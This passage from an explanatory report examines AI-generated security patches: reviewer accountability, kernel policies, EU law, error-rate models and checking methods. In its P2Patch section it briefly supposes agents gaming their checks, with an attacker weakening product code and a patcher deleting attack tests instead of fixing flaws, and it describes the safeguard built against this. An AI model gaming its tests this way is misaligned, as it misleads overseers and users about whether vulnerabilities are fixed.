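### Is the approver a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. Elish argues that blaming that person can protect the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

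One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. The plant's managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks. The operators' actions made the accident worse, but early headlines blamed human error and largely left out the instruments and the blockage.

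The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, were in a position closer to a code reviewer's. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on that plane. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had worked, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

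The maker of a fixing tool can avoid blame in a similar way. If the maker describes the tool as producing drafts for a person to review, a wrong draft counts as normal operation, and only the reviewer can have failed. But the reviewer may have fairly little control in practice. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) observes that people accept AI-written changes without being able to see the model's reasoning.

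In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett, a vice president at the security company Veracode, argues that a team should review and accept AI patches like any other change. But he expects agents to produce more code than people can review, so a second automated tool will have to check it. He suggests that 90 per cent of the time, the human check might consist of seeing whether that tool approved the code. A person who relied on that approval would be accepting a change without having examined it, and would be an obvious candidate for blame if it failed.

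Elish concludes that a crumple zone is most likely right after a highly publicised accident, when the operator had some visible chance to act. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, did not produce one. People mostly blamed its software. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

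Wrong security fixes fit only part of this description. They often come to light slowly, but people may still assign blame before a fair investigation. Debian's flaw was about 20 months old when the project announced it, and people were blaming Roeckx within days. The public record connected him to the change, just as clearly as a merged pull request identifies its approver. Roeckx had real control over the change, so he was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense, but the early criticism did draw attention away from the OpenSSL project's part.

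Reviewers usually have more control than the pilots of Flight 447 did, because they have time to test a patch and can refuse it. It seems fair to hold them accountable when they could realistically have found the mistake and were free to reject the patch. The shop's programmer meets both conditions, but a reviewer of the mruby patch might not have been able to find the mistake, because the real fault was in another part of the program.

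Workload also affects who is accountable. If a manager gives one person 60 proposed fixes to approve in an eight-hour day, each gets eight minutes. The students in the *Program Repair* experiment took longer than that on average and still failed to recognise most wrong patches. A manager who sets such a quota has more control over the number of bad merges than the reviewer does.

The tool's maker can see failures across many customers and can change the model, while a reviewer sees only a few fixes. The maker should therefore bear some responsibility when the same bad patch reaches a thousand customers. But it does not know what each customer's program is supposed to do, so it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every patch that breaks an undocumented feature.

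### Project policies and vendors' terms

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest policies on AI-written patches. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the policy to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers concluded that a human must be accountable for every patch. Sasha Levin, a maintainer, promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. The document came out with version 7.0 and asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming any AI tool they had used.

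The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every kernel patch needs. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence, which only a human can legally do. The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works, but the AI policy also requires the person who submits the patch to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

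The policy also contains a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that is not trivial and then write a fix, which the policy describes as "not optional". It must build and check the fix, discard it if it doesn't work, and state what it could not test. The assistant is not allowed to send anything itself, so a person decides whether to submit the result.

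The kernel's maintainers have chosen the opposite of a flag-only rule. They complain of wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes, and the procedure moves the checking and testing to whoever runs the tool. This is reasonable when the submitter understands the code. Otherwise, the sign-off identifies someone to contact but adds little protection, and the maintainers still have to find the mistake. Other projects have avoided the question by refusing AI-written code. Gentoo, a free operating system based on Linux, banned it in 2024.

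Vendors' terms also make users responsible for review. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 require users to evaluate the accuracy of a model's output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms for Copilot have also left users responsible for the suggestions they accept. Such terms are not unusual, since most open-source licences disclaim any warranty. But a vendor's terms cover only the relationship between the vendor and the shop that uses its tool, and the shop's own customers never agreed to them.

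### Legal duties and liability

European law mostly assigns responsibility to the company that sells a product, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Here is how four sets of rules relate to tools that fix software:

| Rule | Who has the main duty | Does it cover fixes to ordinary software? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker of a defective product | Yes, if the defect causes certain kinds of harm |
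| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer of a product that contains software | Yes, for most commercial products |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Usually not |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | The maker of medical software | No |

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect came from a software update under the maker's control. A company that sends out a faulty fix for a heating controller could therefore be liable if the fix causes a fire in someone's home, even if an employee had approved the AI-written patch in good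 faith.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A leak of the shop's orders would not by itself support a claim under it, although EU data-protection law may let customers claim compensation from the shop. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it would not have applied to Roeckx. It's less clear whether the maker of a fixing tool could be liable. The manufacturer of a defective component can be, but no court has yet decided whether a generated patch counts as a component.

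The Cyber Resilience Act deals with prevention rather than compensation, and will require manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities without delay and test their products' security regularly. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A plausible fix that leaves the flaw open does not fulfil the duty to repair it, even if the alert has closed. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component must also tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it writes. Laurie wanted Debian to do much the same in 2006, though the Act's duties fall on commercial manufacturers, not volunteers.

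Neither law gives special treatment to a fix that a tool proposed. The AI Act is more relevant to the approver, because Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives them information or recommendations for a decision. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support. These rules place some of the responsibility for a bad approval on whoever designed the approver's job.

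Under the EU AI Act, a tool that repairs ordinary code is not normally a high-risk system. The Act reserves that category for uses such as hiring, credit decisions and the safety of critical infrastructure, and its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

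American rules on medical software come closest to distinguishing warnings from recommendations. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. Software could qualify if it offered a doctor a list of options, but generally not if it gave a single specific diagnosis or treatment, or advised on urgent decisions. The agency gave automation bias as one reason.

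In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this position. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor's ability to check the advice therefore matters more than whether the software recommends an action. A generated patch would arguably fail a similar test of the reviewer's ability to check it if the reviewer saw only the changed lines and a list of passed checks.

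## What makes proposed fixes safer to use?

A wrong fix reaches users when the tool writes it, it passes the tests and the reviewer accepts it. A team can improve each of these steps and limit the damage from mistakes that still get through.

### A worked comparison

As a hypothetical example, suppose a team's code has 1,000 real flaws. With warnings alone, programmers fix 100 by hand and get 10 wrong. With a tool that proposes fixes, the team receives fixes for 800 flaws and accepts 600, of which 120 are wrong.

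| | Warnings only | Proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired correctly | 90 | 480 |
| Open, and the team knows it | 900 | 400 |
| Open, but marked closed | 10 | 120 |
| Total still open | 910 | 520 |

Proposed fixes leave far fewer flaws open, but they create twelve times as many cases of false assurance. If a hidden flaw did more than about 4.5 times as much harm as a visible one, this team would be better off with warnings alone.

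The 120 wrong fixes depend on three quantities:

- *p* is the share of generated fixes that are wrong, here 40%.
- *v* is the share of wrong fixes that the tests catch, here 50%.
- *c* is the share of the remaining wrong fixes that reviewers catch, here 25%.

Of the 800 fixes, 480 are correct and 320 are wrong. The tests catch 160 of the wrong ones, and reviewers catch 40 of the other 160. That leaves 120 wrong fixes among the 600 that the team accepts, or 20%. In general, the share of accepted fixes that are wrong is

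*w* = *p*(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*)]

The top line is the share of generated fixes that are wrong but pass both checks. The bottom line adds the correct fixes to that share, giving all the fixes the team accepts.

These inputs are plausible for difficult flaws. The best agent on PatchBench failed 41% of its tasks, and the students in the *Program Repair* experiment recognised 5 of 21 wrong patches (24%). The figure for tests may be too high, because replaying the original crash on PatchBench would have caught about 31% of the patches that failed the full validation.

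The example assumes that the team rejects no correct fixes, that fixes add no new faults, and that nobody repairs the other 400 flaws by hand. The next table changes one input at a time, then combines the three improvements. The tool generates 800 fixes in every row.

| Change to the example | Accepted fixes that are wrong | Open but marked closed | Total still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 120 | 520 |
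| Weaker tests (*v* = 0.3) | 26% | 168 | 520 |
| Half as many wrong fixes (*p* = 0.2) | 9% | 60 | 360 |
| Tests miss half as many (*v* = 0.75) | 11% | 60 | 520 |
| Reviewers miss half as many (*c* = 0.625) | 11% | 60 | 520 |
| All three improvements | 2% | 15 | 360 |

Better checking turns hidden flaws into visible ones, but the flaws remain unless someone tries again after a rejection. Writing better fixes reduces both kinds. Even with all three improvements, the team has 15 hidden flaws, compared with 10 under warnings alone, because it accepts many more fixes.

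Simply being stricter does not help much either. If reviewers rejected half of all fixes at random, they would accept 240 correct fixes and 80 wrong ones. The share of wrong fixes would be 25%, the same as with no review, and 760 flaws would stay open. The students in Amsterdam, who rejected most patches, came fairly close to this.

The three quantities also affect one another. If better tests remove the obvious mistakes, reviewers will see mostly subtle ones and may catch a smaller share of them.

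### Writing fewer wrong fixes

Checking findings before asking for fixes is probably the easiest way to lower *p*. In FLAWED, the rate of clean fixes was about twice as high when the prompt contained checked guidance as when it contained wrong information. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

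A repair tool can check a finding by attacking the program. P2Patch, a repair system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, starts on a patch only after one of its agents has produced a working attack. If three attempts fail, the system reports a failure instead of writing a patch, which happened with 2 of 101 known flaws.

The researchers tested the benefit using "held-out" attacks, which they wrote separately and never showed to the agents. When a working attack was required first, the agents' patches blocked on average 2.7 percentage points more of these held-out attacks, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The scoring may hide some of the benefit because it counted a flaw without an accepted patch as zero, even though a tool that reports failure is safer for a real team than one that proposes a bad fix.

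A team can also ask for fixes only where the tool is likely to succeed. Wheeler says AI is especially good at repairs that change only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and weakest at complex flaws that require knowledge of the particular program to fix.

To see what this restriction costs, suppose half of the 800 fixes in the example are for simple flaws and half are for hard ones, with error rates of 20% and 60%:

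| Kind of flaw | Fixes generated | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | 320 | 30 |
| Hard | 400 | 160 | 90 |

If the team asked for fixes only for the simple flaws, it would have 30 hidden flaws instead of 120. But it would also lose 160 correct repairs of hard flaws, and some of those flaws may be among the most dangerous.

It is hard to know in advance which flaws are simple. A crash report can be misleading, as it was for mruby. The size of the finished patch is another clue, since AI patches that change more files are more likely to contain a vulnerability. However, a patch may be small only because it is incomplete.

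### Labels for safe and unsafe fixes

Many programming tools sort their fixes by risk. Most are linters, which check code for likely mistakes and untidy style. Their fixes come from templates, so a linter's developers can judge each template's risk once and label it.

ESLint's *Core Concepts*, part of the documentation for a popular JavaScript linter, distinguishes "fixes" from "suggestions". A fix must not change how the program works, so a single command can apply all the available fixes. A suggestion might change it, so a programmer has to apply it from an editor. A member of the ESLint project who posts as mdjermanovic proposed adding suggestions for code like this:

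```javascript
if (!key in object) {
    // ...
}
```

In `!key in object`, the exclamation mark means "not", and the programmer probably wanted to know whether `key` is missing from `object`. But JavaScript applies the "not" to `key` first, which gives true or false, and then looks for an entry with that name. The likely repair is `!(key in object)`. This changes what the program does, so somebody should confirm that the programmer intended it.

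Astral's *The Ruff Linter* describes a similar division for Python. By default, Ruff applies only "safe" fixes, which should preserve the program's behaviour. One of its "unsafe" fixes speeds up code that takes the first item from a collection:

```python
list(items)[0]        # before: copies the whole collection
next(iter(items))     # after: takes only the first item
```

For a range of about 100 million numbers, this fix cuts the time from 1.69 seconds to 71 nanoseconds. But if the collection is empty, the new code raises a different kind of error, which other parts of the program may not be written to handle. A team can still apply unsafe fixes, and can change the label for any rule. Oxc's *Automatic fixes*, the documentation for another JavaScript linter, describes a third category for "dangerous" fixes that may break the code.

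The compiler for the programming language Rust attaches one of four labels to each suggestion, which Rust's *Applicability* defines:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `MachineApplicable` | The change is definitely what the programmer intended, or keeps the exact meaning. Tools should apply it automatically. |
| `MaybeIncorrect` | The change should produce valid code, but may not be what the programmer intended. |
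| `HasPlaceholders` | The change has gaps for the programmer to fill in. |
| `Unspecified` | Nobody has recorded how reliable the change is. |

Rust's *Errors and lints*, a guide for people who work on the compiler, tells them to be conservative when they choose a label.

Even careful developers get some labels wrong. ESLint users reported one such mistake in *Bug: rules should not introduce new directives*. In JavaScript, a piece of text such as `"use strict"` at the start of a function is a directive that changes how the rest of the function runs. Some of ESLint's automatic fixes could accidentally create a directive, although such fixes are never supposed to change how code behaves.

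These labels are hard to extend to generated security fixes. A language model writes a new change each time, so an expert can't approve a fix once and reuse that judgement. Security fixes also have to stop the program from doing something it did before. Because this changes behaviour, nearly all of them would be suggestions under ESLint's definition.

When a fix is applied without review, *c* is also zero. If tests caught half of the wrong fixes, *p* would have to be below about 2% to keep the share of wrong fixes among those applied under 1%. A simple, well-tested template might achieve that, but the AI agents in the studies of security repair were wrong far more often. A model that has misunderstood a flaw may be just as wrong about its fix, so it would be more useful for the tool to list which attacks it tried and what it could not test than to label its own fixes as safe.

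### Testing a fix with new inputs

A team can raise *v* by testing each fix with inputs that the tool did not use to write it. In PatchBench, unit tests and inputs like these showed that many fixes were faulty even though they had stopped the original crash. A team repairing a new flaw has no reference fix to show what the correct outputs are, but it can still learn a lot by comparing the program before and after the change.

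Testing a fix against variations on the original attack can reveal that it is too narrow. For the online shop's query, changing `OR` to `or` would be enough to expose the bad fix. Harmless inputs can reveal a fix that is too broad, such as one that switches off the search page. The team could search for thousands of real customer names before and after the fix and look at every result that changed.

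Some of those changes will be improvements. A search for O'Brien fails in the original program because the apostrophe breaks the query, and it works once the shop passes the name separately from the query. Someone therefore has to check the differences, but this is much easier than working out the right result for every input.

Projects that already use fuzzers can also run them on the patched program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects and has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) presents automated patches as the next step, because maintainers have to write a fix for each bug the service finds. But fuzzers mostly detect crashes and memory errors. An injection attack can return every customer's orders without crashing anything, so a test for it has to check which orders came back.

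### Separating the checker from the writer

An agent that writes a fix and then tests it may make the same wrong assumption both times. P2Patch reduces this risk by using one agent to attack the program and another to repair it:

1. The attacking agent writes an attack that works on the original program.
2. The patching agent changes the program until that attack fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
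4. Any new attack that works becomes another test that the patch must pass, and the patching agent tries again.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds. A separate program runs the attacks and records the results, so neither agent judges its own success. The program also undoes any changes the attacking agent makes to the product's code or the patching agent makes to the attacks. Otherwise the attacking agent could weaken the code to make its attacks succeed, and the patching agent could delete an attack instead of fixing the flaw.

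Iranmanesh and colleagues compared this method with a single attempt by the same model, using their held-out attacks:

| Measure | Single attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Average share blocked of attacks that the official fix also stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Average share blocked of attacks that the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Flaws for which the patch blocked every attack in the first row | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
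| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. By the first measure, 17 patches were better, 3 were worse and 81 were the same. At an extra $1.64 per flaw, the team would spend about $12 for each net improvement, which is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

The attacking agent kept defeating patches as the rounds went on. It defeated 41% in the first round and about half in the fourth, though only eight runs got that far. In four of those eight, it was still finding new attacks when it reached the limit. A failed search is therefore only modest evidence that a patch is complete. Some of the successful attacks may have been variations on earlier ones, because the software checked only that each attack worked and did not repeat an earlier command.

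In the main experiment, both agents used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could have had the same blind spots. Using a different model for the attacks might help. A team can also use OSS-CRS, software now hosted by OpenSSF, to run several complete repair systems on the same flaw, but somebody still has to recognise which of their patches is right.

### Helping reviewers to notice mistakes

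Tool makers can try to raise *c* by changing what the reviewer sees first. A reviewer who first learns the cause of the flaw can check whether the patch removes it, while one who starts with a finished patch is likely to ask whether it looks reasonable. In mruby, "the virtual machine read a value that was not an array" describes only the crash. A reviewer who asked where the bad value came from might have rejected the patch.

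Rust's *Errors and lints* recommends a similar order, in which the main error message describes only the problem and a separate "help" note gives any proposed solution. Rust's developers adopted this rule to make messages clear, not to protect against automation bias.

Showing the cause first can fail if the tool has the cause wrong, as in the space-capsule experiment. It is safer for the tool to show the evidence for its diagnosis as well as its conclusion, such as the path from the web page to the database query, because a reviewer can compare that path with the code.

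A tool could also have reviewers record their own judgement before it shows them the fix. They could write just one sentence about where the repair belongs or what a successful attack would look like. If their answer didn't match the proposed patch, they would have a reason to investigate.

An experiment on a very different task suggests that withholding advice at first can help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, while others had to request it or wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Some people still followed wrong advice, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

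Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but a reviewer may need an hour to form an opinion about a complex flaw. If reviewers are asked for that opinion on every fix, they will probably start typing anything that lets them continue, so it makes more sense to ask only for large or security-critical changes.

### Planting wrong fixes

A team cannot improve *c* reliably without measuring it, and approval rates do not measure it. Airport security solves this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they noticed the weapon.

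A software team could similarly mix known wrong fixes into the review queue. Each planted fix should pass the usual tests, since *c* describes what reviewers catch after testing. The review system must block the planted fix from being merged, even if the reviewer approves it, and should explain the mistake straight afterwards. That would give reviewers feedback they rarely get from real security fixes.

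The queue should also include fixes known to be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every fix would get a perfect score. The correct fixes could come from the team's own history or from the thousands of patches that 1Password published, although reviewers might recognise the published ones.

Small samples give only a rough estimate of *c*. If reviewers catch 5 of 20 planted fixes, the estimate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. If they catch 50 of 200, the interval still runs from about 19% to 32%. A small team may need months to collect 200 results, though it could find out much sooner if its reviewers are missing nearly all the planted fixes.

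Reviewers also need to agree to being tested with deliberately flawed fixes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota caused an outcry over an experiment that tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would notice flaws in patches. The researchers had sent them deliberately flawed patches without permission. A senior maintainer banned further contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Volunteers had spent time on the patches and had reason to worry that bad code might reach real users. A company can avoid most of these problems by asking its reviewers first and keeping the planted fixes away from public projects.

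### Gradual release and rollback

Gradual release does not change *p*, *v* or *c*, but it can limit the harm from a wrong fix that was not caught before release. The team first installs the change on a small share of its machines, perhaps 1%, and watches for errors. If none appear, it installs the change more widely. Otherwise, it can return to the previous version, which is called rollback.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 showed why fixes need a small first release as well as a way to roll them back. CrowdStrike sent the update for its security software to customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers could no longer start properly and people had to repair them by hand. A small first release would probably have revealed the fault with much less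 damage.

Both methods work best on visible failures. Users will complain within minutes if a fix breaks logins, but if it leaves the shop's query open to attack, the first 1% of machines to get it will look healthy. The team would have to keep attacking those machines to find out whether the flaw was still there.

Rolling back a security fix restores the original flaw. The team may need to switch off the affected feature until another fix is ready, and must reopen the alert so that nobody assumes the problem is gone. A rollback also doesn't repair some damage, such as the weak keys that Debian systems had already generated.

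Gradual release can also help attackers. Once an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw, which puts users still waiting for the update in more danger. For a flaw that is easy to exploit, it may be better to test privately for longer and then release the fix quickly.

### OpenSSF's advice

In October 2026 OpenSSF published a free guide for developers on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It concentrates on general principles because particular tools change so quickly. The evidence for its main recommendations varies:

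| Advice | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Do not presume that AI can fix every vulnerability | Yes. FLAWED and PatchBench both found many failures on complex flaws. |
| Require automated tests and human review before merging | Partly. Each catches some wrong fixes, but students often accepted wrong patches that had passed the tests. |
| Turn each fixed vulnerability into a permanent test | Partly. P2Patch kept successful attacks as tests and produced better patches, but its researchers did not measure this step separately. |
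| Run the AI more than once | Partly. In CWE-bench, retrying helped on some tasks but not on others. |
| Separate finding a flaw from confirming it | Not by P2Patch, which separates attacking from patching. OpenSSF's announcement gives a reason for this advice but no measurements. |

The second recommendation is a sensible minimum, but "human review" can mean anything from a careful attempt to break the patch to a quick look at the summary. When a team turns a fixed vulnerability into a test, the test should cover the original attack and every variation the team can find.

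The guide also recommends running AI in a sandbox, with a person approving risky actions and a way to stop the system. These precautions limit what an agent can damage while it works, but they don't make its patches more likely to be right.

### Costs and delays

Extra model use is cheap compared with people's time. At P2Patch's average prices, 800 fixes would cost about $1,300 more than single attempts at them. An extra half-hour of human checking per fix would take 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person.

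Large projects would find this hard to sustain. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to OpenSSF. Spending another half hour on each would have taken over 200 hours, which is more than a month's work for one person. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) warns that a surge of patches will also strain the systems for releasing software, upgrading it and showing that it complies with regulations. A wrong fix adds to that strain twice, because users have to install both it and its replacement.

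Careful checking also leaves flaws open longer, and attackers are getting faster. OpenSSF quotes CrowdStrike's estimate that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in a year. That figure counts attacks, so it doesn't show how soon attackers exploit a particular flaw.

A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes *d* days and lowers the share of wrong fixes from *w*₁ to *w*₂, and that a wrong fix would otherwise leave the flaw open for *L* days. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the check reduces total exposure when

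*d* < (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *L*

If checking cuts the share of wrong fixes from 20% to 10%, and a wrong fix would last a year, the check is worth a delay of up to 36 days. This assumes that a wrong fix blocks no attacks and that the team quickly replaces any wrong fix it catches. But the rate of attacks is rarely constant. If the flaw is already public and attacks are 20 times as frequent during the delay as they are later, the longest worthwhile delay falls to less than two days.

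A team can sometimes avoid the choice by switching off the vulnerable feature while it checks the fix. The online shop could disable its order search for an afternoon, and staff could look up orders another way. A hospital or power company may not be able to switch off the affected system. It might have to install a partial fix immediately, but it can keep the alert open until somebody has checked whether the flaw is gone.
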